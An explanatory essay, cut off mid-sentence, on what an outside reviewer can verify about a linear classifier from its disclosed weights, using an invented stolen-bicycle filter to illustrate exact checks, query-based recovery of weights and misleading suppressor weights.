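# Auditing a linear classifier by its weights: what an outside reviewer can verify

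## How a linear classifier reaches a decision, and what an audit of it asks

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by multiplying each measured property of a case by a fixed number, adding the results and comparing the total with a cut-off. The best-known version is logistic regression, which statisticians were using to analyse yes-or-no data by the 1960s, most of all in medicine. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) recount in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that language processing researchers adopted it in the 1990s. Spam filters can work this way, as do some of the scores that public bodies use to select benefit claimants for checks.

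A linear classifier's whole rule fits in a list of numbers, so anyone who has the list can redo a decision with pencil and paper. Nobody can do that with a large neural network. The list may still not be enough for an outsider to confirm what the classifier is for, although some people conclude that publishing it solves this problem of oversight.

### The arithmetic

A feature, x_j, is one measured property of a case, such as whether a certain word occurs in a message. A weight, w_j, is the fixed number by which the classifier multiplies that feature. The intercept, b, is a constant that goes into every sum. Together they give the score:

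$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

The classifier flags a case if its score exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression adds one step, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}$$

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, large positive scores give p near 1, and large negative scores give p near 0. Flagging every case with a score above 0 is therefore the same as flagging every case with p above 0.5.

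In an invented example, the operator (the body that runs the classifier) wants a filter on a classified-ads site to flag messages selling stolen bicycles. Each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is a score of 0. "Eastside" is a district of the town.

| | Weight | Message with "bike", "cash", "Eastside" | Same message without "Eastside" |
|---|---|---|---|
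| "bike" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| "cash" | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "serial" | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Eastside" | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Score | | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| p | | about 0.67 | about 0.43 |
| Decision | | flag | no flag |

Each weight has a plausible explanation, such as that thieves want cash or that an honest seller can quote the serial number on the frame. These explanations may be wrong, but the classifier's arithmetic doesn't depend on them. The threshold is a separate choice from the weights. If the operator moved it from 0 to 1, the first message would pass with every weight unchanged.

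The bicycle filter treats a message as a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but ignores their order. O'Connor (2025), in *Text Classification*, gives the example "i hate the actor i love the movie", which becomes a tally of six different words. Swapping "hate" and "love" reverses the reviewer's opinion of the film but leaves the tally unchanged. Similarly, the filter gives "Someone stole my bike in Eastside, cash reward" a score of 0.7, the same score a thief's advertisement might get. O'Connor notes that such representations can still perform well on many tasks, including sentiment classification.

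A linear classifier can respond to a combination of words only if someone has made the combination a feature. An exercise in O'Connor (2024), *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, describes a spam filter whose three features are the counts of "nigerian", "prince" and the phrase "nigerian prince", with weights of −1, −1 and +4. With a zero intercept, a message containing the phrase once scores 2 (p about 0.88), while a message with only one of the words scores −1 (p about 0.27). Choosing the features is therefore part of designing the classifier, and a reviewer works with the features already chosen.

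Features can measure things other than words. Jurafsky and Martin describe a film-review classifier in which one feature is the logarithm of the review's length. Its weight is 0.7 and its value for their sample review is 4.19, so it adds about 2.9 to the score. The exclamation-mark feature has a larger weight, 2.0, but adds nothing because the review has no exclamation mark. Weights can't be compared directly when their features are on different scales, so practitioners often rescale features to a common range first.

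### Where the weights come from

A person can choose the weights by hand. O'Connor notes that a hand-made keyword count is already a linear classifier. More often, a training procedure sets the weights from past cases. Each case has a label, which is the recorded answer that the classifier should predict. For the bicycle filter, the label might be a moderator's decision to remove a message, or a match with a police report. The label can differ from the target, which is what the operator says the classifier is meant to detect.

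Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The usual method, gradient descent, goes through the examples and adds to each weight the product of a small step size, the error (the label minus p) and the value of the feature. Suppose the first training message contains "bike", "cash" and "Eastside" and has the label 1, for stolen. All weights start at 0, so p and the error are both 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weights of the three words and the intercept each rise by 0.05, while the weight of "serial", which is not in the message, stays at 0. "Eastside" gains as much as "cash" because the update does not distinguish a word connected with theft from a word that happened to be in the message. Only further messages can make their weights differ. In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a single step, the weight on *negative* words rises to +0.1 because the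 only review so far was positive but contained two negative words.

Logistic regression sets all its weights jointly. O'Connor contrasts this with naive Bayes, an older linear method that estimates each word's contribution separately by counting. In logistic regression, the weight on "Eastside" depends on which other words are in the list, which matters a good deal when interpreting that weight.

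Unless it is constrained, training also fits coincidences in the data, which is called overfitting. A word that appears by chance only in messages with one label can get a very large weight, and such coincidences are common because most words in any collection of text are rare. Regularisation counters overfitting by adding a penalty for large weights. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights and tends to leave many small weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero, which gives a reviewer a much shorter list to read. O'Connor advises always regularising. The operator chooses the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty shrinks the weights, so the size of a weight partly reflects a setting that the list doesn't show.

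### Four things an overseer may want to confirm

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process. It distinguishes internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties the organisation does not hire, such as regulators or journalists. Auditing is harder for an outside reviewer, a person or body that did not build the classifier and must judge it from what the operator discloses. Such a reviewer might ask any of four questions about the bicycle filter, which discussions of transparency often treat as one.

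1. Which inputs count? The reviewer wants to know whether the district name affects the score, and by how much. Some law asks for roughly this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, explain.

2. What does the classifier target? The operator says stolen bicycles. The filter might in fact pick out cash sales of any kind, or whatever annoyed the moderators. Cen and Alur give a case from Facebook, where around 2017 one of the objectives behind the news feed gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The effect was to amplify emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and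 the public learned of it in 2021 from a whistleblower. A factor of five is an easy number to read. Working out what it would promote was harder.

3. Does it single out a group? Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure this as the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for another. New York City's Local Law 144 has a similar idea behind it: employers who use automated hiring tools need a yearly bias audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The question is about outcomes, and it can arise even when no feature names a group.

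4. Is this the model in use? The operator hands over five numbers and a threshold, and somewhere a computer filters messages. The two may not match, and nobody need have lied. When Bekavac and Mayer went through the recommender code that X (formerly Twitter) has published, they found code from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer reaches, with 36 references to parameters that a less careful reader would have taken for live ones.

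A site could publish the true weights of a filter that doesn't catch what it is meant to catch, or it could run a harmless filter and publish the weights of a different one. So an overseer who has answered one of the four questions still has to answer the other three.

### What the operator may disclose

Operators rarely hand over everything, citing trade secrets, privacy and security. The law often backs them. For example, Cen and Alur quote a clause in California's consumer privacy act under which its rules on risk assessments never require a business to disclose a trade secret. A reviewer usually receives a selection from five kinds of material.

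An audit first needs the weights, the intercept and the threshold. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count them as part of white-box access, meaning full access to a system's inner workings. A release can easily omit them while appearing to disclose a lot. Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of X's code into four classes: those that outsiders can inspect fully, those whose logic is visible but whose values come from elsewhere, those where only a call to a hidden service is visible, and those that appear by name only. The second class includes a factor that lowers the ranking of posts from accounts a user does not follow. Its default in the code is 0.75, but the production system may override it. A formula for the bicycle filter published without its weights would belong in the same class, because a reader could see how the filter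 uses "Eastside" but not how much it counts.

The code that makes the features determines what every weight refers to, including whether "bikes" counts as "bike" and whether "eastside" counts as "Eastside". O'Connor describes a common trick for handling negation, which attaches a marker to every word between a "didn't" and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" in "didn't like" becomes a different feature from plain "like". Jurafsky and Martin mention systems that convert each feature's description into an integer, in which case the list of weights may contain no words. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of learned models that stand in for power-grid calculations, states that a test of learned behaviour needs the trained weights, the exact preprocessing, the statistics used for rescaling and the order of the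 feature columns. Those models are far more complicated than a list of word weights, but a reviewer who gets the column order wrong will misread that list too.

Population data show who sends messages to the site in practice and how often each word occurs in them. Answering the third question depends heavily on these data. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and used a neural network as the auditor, which estimated the gap between two groups from 4 to 100 queries. They varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's network and the depth of access to the model's internals. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the inputs included group membership, whereas messages about bicycles do not record the sender's origin.

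Training data and labels show what the classifier was trained to reproduce. Casper and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and deployment details, and argue that such material lets auditors trace a problem to a developer's decision. Cen and Alur warn that training data alone reveal little about a particular model, because the same data can yield many different models. Logistic regression varies less than most models because its loss function has at most one minimum. The starting point of training therefore does not affect the result, but the choice of features and the strength of the penalty still do.

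Finally, a reviewer may be able to send her own messages to the live filter and see which ones it flags. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists access to deployed versions and system logs among the things companies can offer auditors. Cen and Alur regard the ability to query the trained model as the minimum for any meaningful audit, because the evidence then concerns the specific system under review. Casper and colleagues think queries alone are too weak, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even if its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them.

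Cen and Alur call the results of such queries "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which seems too strong. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, simulate a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They find that access to the model's internals, especially its early hidden layers, is decisive for catching this. A linear classifier has no hidden layers. With its weights and feature code, a reviewer can compute what the answer should have been, but only for the filter the operator disclosed.

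## What the weights prove on their own

If the operator has handed over the true weights and the code that computes the features, the overseer can see every feature that can move the score and exactly how much it does so. Words that aren't in the list of weights have no direct effect on any message's score. Each listed word pushes the score in the same direction every time, so the operator can't easily hide an exception in the rule. To catch every message that mentions a certain journalist, for example, the operator would have to include her name, or other words that identify her, as features with weights large enough to notice. The overseer can check all this without believing the operator's account of its intentions or knowing anything about training.

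### Scanners that hide their weights

Such an inspection would be most useful where the public can't check anything itself, as with proposals to scan private messages while they stay encrypted. In *Safe crime detection*, Trask (2017) proposed surveillance that would invade only the privacy of criminals. He combined a neural network with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce a result only the key holder can read. His prototype, built on a spam dataset, concealed both the data and the model. Heston, in *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, cites Trask and compares the idea to a bomb-sniffing dog, which doesn't need to look inside the bag. She also expects a trade-off between efficacy and transparency, and thinks it would be worse if the party with the data and the party with the algorithm each kept its part secret.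 She writes that obscuring the process does harm if the algorithm is biased or inaccurate.

Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*, used logistic regression instead. In their scenario, a government agency looks for messages that support the Islamic State. They trained the classifier on bag-of-words representations of 37,000 messages containing 44,000 different words. The agency encrypts the weights and the intercept and sends them to every citizen's messaging device. The device multiplies each encrypted weight by the matching word feature, adds up the results and returns an encrypted score. The agency decrypts the score and converts it into a probability. If the probability is above the threshold, the agency has grounds for a warrant to read the person's messages.

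Bowditch and colleagues chose this model largely because it takes little computation. Homomorphic encryption makes complicated calculations very slow, but one of the two schemes they tried, Paillier, handles additions well, and a linear score consists mostly of additions. The agency hides the weights from citizens so that nobody can practise getting past the scanner, just as passengers can't experiment with an airport metal detector at home. Bowditch and colleagues name no outside body that would inspect the weights. They concede that the agency could slip in an encrypted function that copies the whole message back to it, but they simply assume it doesn't want to.

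*Pretzel* (Gupta, Fingler and colleagues, 2016) describes an email system of the same name that lets a provider filter spam in emails it can't read. The system uses linear classifiers because they are accurate enough and secure computation handles linear operations with tolerable overhead. The provider sends its encrypted weights to the user's computer, which computes the encrypted score, masks it with a random number and returns it. A second protocol then removes the mask and releases only the verdict. Users know which algorithm the provider runs but not its parameters, which the provider has paid to develop and wants to keep private. Pretzel has no built-in protection against a provider that follows the protocol but designs its model to extract the content of an email. Gupta and colleagues rely on context to address that risk, and note that worried users can opt out, possibly for a fee.

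The two linear systems use readable models for reasons unrelated to readability, and the models are kept secret from the people whose messages they scan. Inspection could still be useful, because a judge or a regulator bound to secrecy could read the list of weights on the public's behalf. With the feature code, she could also tell a weighted sum of words from a function that copies messages. What else she could establish depends on the checks available to her.

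### Exact checks on the bicycle filter

The simplest check is of a feature's direct effect, the change in the score when that feature changes and all others stay fixed. For a word, this equals its weight, so adding "Eastside" to a message raises the score by 1.0 whatever else the message contains. The change in probability does depend on the other words. The probability rises from 0.12 to 0.27 if the message contains none of the filter's other words, and from 0.43 to 0.67 if it contains "bike" and "cash".

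A weight of zero therefore proves that a feature has no direct effect. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, state the converse as well: in a linear classifier, changing a feature can change some prediction if and only if its weight is not zero. Their result is for features that can take any real value. With such features a reviewer can always find a case close enough to the threshold, or a change large enough, to tip the decision. Words are either present or absent, which makes a difference here. The bicycle filter has only 16 possible combinations of words, so a reviewer can list them all:

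| Other words in the message | Score without "serial" | Score with "serial" |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| "bike" | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| "Eastside" | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| "cash" | −0.8 | −2.3 |
| "bike", "Eastside" | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| "bike", "cash" | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| "cash", "Eastside" | 0.2 (flag) | −1.3 |
| "bike", "cash", "Eastside" | 0.7 (flag) | −0.8 |

The filter flags a message only if it contains "cash" and "Eastside" and does not contain "serial". It therefore misses any advertisement for a stolen bicycle that doesn't name the Eastside district, even if the seller asks for cash. A reader who ranked the weights would probably describe the filter as being mostly about cash, because "cash" has the largest positive weight. But "cash", "Eastside" and "serial" are equally decisive, although their weights are 1.2, 1.0 and −1.5, since each changes the decision in two of the eight combinations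 of the other words.

"Bike" has a weight of 0.5 but never changes a decision. The filter would flag "Sofa for sale in Eastside, cash only", which doesn't fit the operator's description of the filter very well. So the weights can sometimes refute a claim about the target, though confirming one is harder.

These conclusions depend on the intercept and the threshold as much as on the weights. If the operator lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.4, the filter would also flag messages with "bike" and "cash" but no "Eastside". "Eastside" would no longer be necessary, and "bike" could change whether a message is flagged. With a threshold of 1, the filter would flag nothing, since its highest possible score is 0.7.

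The reviewer can find that highest score without a table by adding all the positive weights to the intercept. Adding all the negative weights instead gives the lowest score, −3.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.67 and 0.03, so the filter never assigns a probability above 0.67 that a bicycle is stolen. The highest score also gives a quick test for necessary conditions. It exceeds the threshold by 0.7, so if a word's weight is at least 0.7, ignoring the sign, no listing can exceed the threshold unless that word is present (for a positive weight) or absent (for a negative one). "Cash", "Eastside" and "serial" pass this test and "bike" fails it.

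The quick test assumes every combination of features can occur. In O'Connor's spam example, no message can contain "nigerian prince" without also containing "nigerian" and "prince", so adding up the positive weights overstates the score a real message can reach. A reviewer needs the feature code to notice this.

Twelve of the 16 combinations in the table have a score that no other combination has, so anyone who sees the exact score can usually work out which of the four words a message contains. In Bowditch and colleagues' encrypted scanner, the agency sees the exact score. A malicious agency could choose weights whose last few digits act as a code for particular words, without noticeably changing any decision. An inspector with the weights could look for such digits, but a citizen with only the encrypted weights could not. Pretzel limits this leak because the provider sees only the masked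 score.

### Which checks still work with thousands of features

A table can list sixteen combinations, but not the 2 to the power of 44,000 combinations that 44,000 words have. Some of the checks remain practical at that size and others don't. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, sorted several such questions by how fast the work grows with the number of features. Their features take the values 0 and 1, and their linear classifier is the perceptron, which outputs yes or no. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the analysis from questions about one decision (local) to questions about the whole rule (global).

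| Question | Answer for the bicycle filter | Difficulty with many 0/1 features |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips this decision? | One word, for a message with "bike", "cash" and "Eastside" | Polynomial time (Barceló and colleagues) |
| Which smallest set of features settles this decision? | For the same message: "cash" and "Eastside" present, "serial" absent | Polynomial time (Barceló and colleagues) |
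| Which smallest set of features settles every decision? | "cash", "Eastside", "serial" | coNP-complete (Bassan and colleagues) |
| Can this feature ever matter? | "bike" can't, the others can | coNP-complete (Bassan and colleagues) |
| How many combinations does the classifier flag? | 2 of 16 | #P-complete (Barceló and colleagues) |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which usually makes the problem manageable. For the other two classes, no known method runs in polynomial time in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

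The smallest change is easy to find because the features don't interact in the score. For a flagged message, the reviewer lists how much each possible change would lower the score: 0.5 for deleting "bike", 1.2 for deleting "cash", 1.0 for deleting "Eastside" and 1.5 for adding "serial". She then applies the largest reductions first until the score falls to the threshold. Here, adding "serial" is enough. A thief who knew the weights would type that word, the kind of evasion Bowditch and colleagues want to prevent. Checking whether a set of features settles a decision is just as easy. The reviewer gives every other feature the value least favourable to the decision and sees whether the decision holds.

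Global questions are harder because no particular message fixes the values. For example, "bike" can matter only if some combination of the other words has a score above −0.5 and no higher than 0, so that adding the 0.5 for "bike" carries the message over the threshold. In the bicycle filter, no combination falls in that range, since the scores without "bike" jump from −0.8 to 0.2. In a long list, searching for such a combination is closely related to the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Bassan and colleagues base their proof for the smallest settling set on this problem.

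They also prove that every classifier whose decision varies has exactly one minimal set of features that determines all its decisions. Changing any one of these features alone changes the decision in at least one case, and the other features never affect it. A computer can find this set in polynomial time for a decision tree, but the task is coNP-complete for a perceptron, as it is for a neural network with hidden layers. By this measure, a linear classifier's individual decisions are transparent, but the classifier as a whole is no more transparent than a neural network.

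That conclusion is less of an obstacle to an audit than it sounds, because the hardness results concern the worst cases, which need weights with many digits. Barceló and colleagues show that if the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can count the flagged combinations exactly. It goes through the features one at a time and records how many combinations lead to each possible total. Rounded weights can be multiplied to make them whole numbers. Multiplying by 10, for example, turns the bicycle filter's 0.5, 1.2, −1.5 and 1.0 into 5, 12, −15 and 10. If an operator rounded 44,000 weights between −5 and 5 to two decimals, there would be at most about 22 million possible totals, and the calculation would take roughly a trillion additions, which a modern computer can manage.

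The reviewer can use the same counts to check whether "bike" ever changes the result. Adding a word with a positive weight can only turn a pass into a flag, so the reviewer compares the number of flagged combinations with and without the word. For "bike" both numbers are 1, so it never changes the result. With unrounded weights, a reviewer can still approximate the count efficiently, as Barceló and colleagues also prove, but an approximation can't establish that a difference is exactly zero.

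A more practical problem is that exact global answers tend to be uninformative when the word list is long. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) points out that a set of features that settles every decision often includes nearly all of them, because a feature can be left out only if it never changes a decision. On a list of 44,000 words, almost any word will change the decision on some conceivable message, though that message may contain 9,000 other listed words and be one that nobody would write. The test for necessary conditions has the opposite problem. A long list allows such a high maximum score that no single word is indispensable. A reviewer can partly fix this by considering only messages with, say, at most 30 different listed words. The highest score for such a message is the intercept plus the 30 largest positive weights, which is quick to compute.

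Counting has a similar limitation, since it treats every combination of words as equally likely, regardless of what people on the site write. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human readers. Experiments are needed to determine whether people or language models find faults when they read a list of weights.

### What the weights add to queries

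A reviewer without the weights may be able to work them out by sending messages to the filter. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) introduced the method as an attack on commercial services that return a probability with each answer. The formula log(p / (1 − p)) converts the probability p back into the score, and each score gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, for a logistic regression with d features, d + 1 random queries recover the d weights and the intercept with high probability.

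Five messages are enough to recover the bicycle filter's intercept and four weights. A message with none of the four words scores −2.0, which is the intercept. A message with only "cash" scores −0.8, so the weight of "cash" is 1.2. Testing each of the other three words alone gives their weights in the same way. If the operator reports the scores precisely and honestly, publishing the weights reveals little more.

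The one large exception is that the reviewer has to know what the features are. If the filter had a fifth feature for "Northgate", another district, no message made up of the four known words would reveal it. A reviewer with only queries would have to guess which other words to try, while a complete list of features shows that there are only four.

If the bicycle filter returns only yes or no, without a score, the reviewer can't recover its weights even by sending it all 16 combinations. Another filter, with weights of 0 for "bike", 1 for "cash", −1 for "serial" and 1 for "Eastside", and an intercept of −1.5, makes the same 16 decisions. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two classifiers that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. By this definition, whether "bike" can change a decision is testable, but whether its weight is zero is not.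 The reviewer still learns what the filter decides for every combination, which may be all she needs.

Learning the rule for real-valued features from yes-or-no answers takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the error the reviewer accepts. For 44,000 features and an error of 1%, that is about 200,000 queries, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Finding out whether "Eastside" matters takes far fewer queries. The reviewer can send random pairs of messages that differ only in that word, and about 300 pairs give her a 95% chance of catching a feature that changes the decision in at least 1% of pairs. This baseline, which Yadav and colleagues describe, works for any kind of classifier.

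Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. For a linear classifier with real-valued features, the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector, so the difference between the input and its counterfactual gives all the weights up to a common scale factor. Yadav and colleagues therefore need only one query to check whether a feature has a non-zero weight. The counterfactual also lies on the boundary, so this one answer determines every yes-or-no decision, although not the probabilities.

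In the bicycle filter, the counterfactual for a message with "bike", "cash" and "Eastside" would contain about 0.93 of "bike", 0.83 of "cash", 0.21 of "serial" and 0.86 of "Eastside". No such message exists, and the nearest real one differs by a single word, so the reviewer would learn only one influential word from the operator's answer. Another type of explanation, the anchor, describes a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case anchors save no queries, but with typical anchors Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries on a census dataset about income.

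All of this assumes that the operator tells the truth. If it returns correct decisions with false counterfactuals, the reviewer can search between the input and the claimed nearest counterfactual for a closer input with the opposite decision, which would prove the claim false. False scores from a linear classifier are also easy to catch if the operator is careless. Once five answers have fixed the bicycle filter's weights, every further score must agree with them, so "bike" with "cash" must return −0.3. An operator who answers everything from a different linear classifier will pass this test. Yadav and colleagues accept that an auditor can't detect such a substitution from the answers, and suggest that the operator hand its model to a trusted third party who answers in its place. Disclosed weights would expose the substitution unless the operator disclosed the substitute's weights.

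## Why a word's weight can mislead about what the classifier detects

Readers can draw wrong conclusions from the bicycle filter's weights even if the operator has disclosed the true weights of the filter it runs. Each weight gives a word's exact direct effect, but most readers want to infer more. They take a large weight to mean that a word is important, a positive weight to mean that it is a sign of theft, and a negative weight to mean that it is a sign of honesty.

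### Units and rare words

The size of a weight depends partly on the unit used to measure its feature. If the filter also used the asking price, a weight of 0.002 per euro would give the same scores as a weight of 0.2 per hundred euros. Either way, a price of 500 euros would add 1.0 to the score, nearly as much as "cash".

Words are all measured in the same unit, but some are much rarer than others. Suppose "tandem" has a weight of +4.0 and occurs in one message out of 10,000, while "cash" has a smaller weight and occurs in 3,000 of them. A reader who ranked the words by weight would put "tandem" first, although it affects only one message.

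The usual correction is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. The operator then multiplies the weight by the same number to keep the scores the same. For a word that occurs in a share p of messages, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.46 for "cash" and 0.01 for "tandem". The standardised weights are 0.55 and 0.04, so "cash" now ranks far above "tandem".

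Standardised weights better show what the filter mostly reacts to, but they are worse for finding rare targets. If a filter caught every mention of a certain journalist, for instance, her name would drop towards the bottom of the list. A reviewer therefore needs to read both the raw and the standardised weights.

### Words that occur together

Suppose sellers on the site write "quick" and "sale" only in the phrase "quick sale". Of two otherwise identical filters, one gives the words weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives them 5 and −4. In both filters, the two words together add 1 to the score of a message with the phrase and 0 to any other, so the filters score every past message the same. Someone reading the second filter's weights would think that "quick" is a strong sign of a dishonest seller and "sale" is a sign of an honest one.

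The filters give different results when a message breaks the pattern. With the bicycle filter's other weights, "Bike with quick release wheels" scores −1.0 under the first filter, which passes it, and 3.5 under the second, which flags it. The weights are thus a good guide to how each filter would treat an unusual message, but not to which of the two words is related to theft.

Regularisation usually prevents weights like 5 and −4, because their L2 penalty is 82 times that of 0.5 and 0.5. But the L2 penalty also spreads an effect over all the words that share it. If ten words always occurred together and jointly added 1 to the score, each would get a weight of 0.1 and look negligible. Many small weights can add up to a large difference between groups in the same way. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, so training may drop "sale" even if thieves write it.

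### One weight for several meanings

A bag of words ignores context, so "cash" adds the same 1.2 points in "no cash" as in "cash only". O'Connor's trick of marking negated words helps here, but it doesn't separate a word's different senses.

"Hot" can mean stolen, but it also occurs in "hot pink". Suppose 100 training messages contain the word. In 20 of them it means stolen, and all 20 have the label 1. In the other 80 it refers to a colour, and only 4 of those have the label 1, the same 5% as among messages without the word. Overall, 24 of the 100 messages have the label 1, so the odds of that label are six times as high as for other messages. If "hot" were the only feature, logistic regression without a penalty would give it a weight of ln 6, or about 1.8. The filter would then add 1.8 points to an advertisement for a hot pink bicycle, where the word should add 0, and the same 1.8 points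 would be too few when "hot" means stolen.

Some systems go further and make unrelated words share a weight. In feature hashing, a formula converts each word into a number within a fixed range, and the classifier stores one weight for each number. This saves memory because the system doesn't need to keep a word list. If a system assigns 44,000 words to 10,000 numbers, each number covers 4.4 words on average. Even with a million numbers, about 1,900 of the words would share a number with another word. If "cash" and the surname "Moreau" get the same number, every seller who signs as Moreau gets 1.2 extra points.

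A reviewer who has the formula can run a dictionary through it and list the words that share each weight. But the formula assigns every possible string of letters to a weight, so a name or misspelling that never occurred in training can still change the score, which a word list would prevent.

### Suppressors

A suppressor is a feature that is uninformative alone but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe how suppressors mislead brain researchers, who train linear classifiers to tell mental states apart and then read the weights as a map of the regions involved. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the disturbance:

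$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting the second sensor's reading from the first's recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Because the weights are equally large, a reader would wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut based on a map of such weights.

The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a filter should flag sellers who ask for cash. Half of all sellers do, and each writes the word once. The site's app also adds "Cash or card accepted" to half of all messages, regardless of the seller, and "card" appears nowhere else. The filter's features are word counts, with a weight of 1 for "cash" and −1 for "card".

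| Seller asks for cash (s) | App adds the line (d) | Count of "cash" | Count of "card" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, this filter makes no mistakes. Messages with and without "card" are equally likely to come from sellers who ask for cash. The word helps the filter only by showing that the app has added a "cash" of its own. Someone reading the weights would naturally, but wrongly, think that sellers who take cards rarely ask for cash.

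A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight of the informative feature. Haufe and colleagues construct a case with two classes and two features, where only one feature's average differs between the classes. The noise in the two features is negatively correlated, so the classifier removes it by adding them. The best weight for the uninformative feature is twice the weight for the informative one. The informative feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, compared with 0.92 for the weighted sum.

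*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker for a disease might have different normal levels in men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A classifier would diagnose the disease better if it subtracted the normal level for the patient's sex, which requires putting a weight on sex. A clinician who saw that weight might wrongly conclude that one sex gets the disease more often.

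An overseer looking for discrimination could mistake a weight on sex for evidence of it. Suppose illness raises a marker by 1, and the marker's normal level is 2 for women and 0 for men. The classifier subtracts 2 from the marker for women and nothing for men, so every sick patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0. Removing the weight on sex would make healthy women score higher than sick men.

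### The covariance remedy

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into what they call an activation pattern. The pattern describes how strongly each feature reflects whatever the score captures. It is based on the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \text{score})}{\text{Var}(\text{score})}$$

In the example with two sensors, the score equals s. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of x₁ with the score is var(s) = 1, and the covariance of x₂ with the score is cov(d, s) = 0. The weights (1, −1) therefore become the pattern (1, 0), where the suppressor x₂ has a value of 0.

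For a word that is either present or absent, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average score of messages with the word and the average score of messages without it. Here p is the fraction of messages that contain the word. In the card example, both averages are 0.5, so the covariance for "card" is 0.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 features, in which they knew where the signal was and a strong disturbance overlapped part of it. The weights of logistic regression had correlations with the true pattern of 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the L1 penalty and 0.76 with the L2 penalty. The patterns computed from those weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. Every set of weights included large weights in an area without signal, and these recurred so reliably across the datasets that they would have passed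 a significance test.

Brain researchers use such patterns to check what a classifier relies on. For instance, *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, a study of devices that people control by imagining movements, computes the patterns to see whether the signals the classifier uses come from the sensorimotor cortex, as they should.

To compute a pattern, an outside reviewer needs a sample of cases as well as the weights, because the pattern depends on how the features vary together. Suppose the app adds its line to 75% of messages from sellers who ask for cash and to 25% of the others. The weights remain 1 and −1, and the filter still makes no mistakes. But the covariance of "card" with the score is now +0.125, because messages with "card" are flagged three times as often as messages without it. So a word with a weight of −1 can be unrelated to being flagged, or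 it can be common in flagged messages. An operator who picks the sample can influence which of these the reviewer sees.

The weights can replace the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated with one another. Each feature's covariance with the classifier's score is then its weight times its variance, so the covariance has the same sign as the weight and is zero when the weight is zero. Haufe and colleagues think brain data almost never meet this condition. Words in messages are correlated too, because people write in phrases and about topics.

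### Explanation methods have the same problem

A reviewer might hope to avoid the problem by using one of the standard tools for explaining a model's predictions. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out mathematically what many of these tools report for a classifier with one informative feature and one suppressor. The best weights for such a classifier have the ratio

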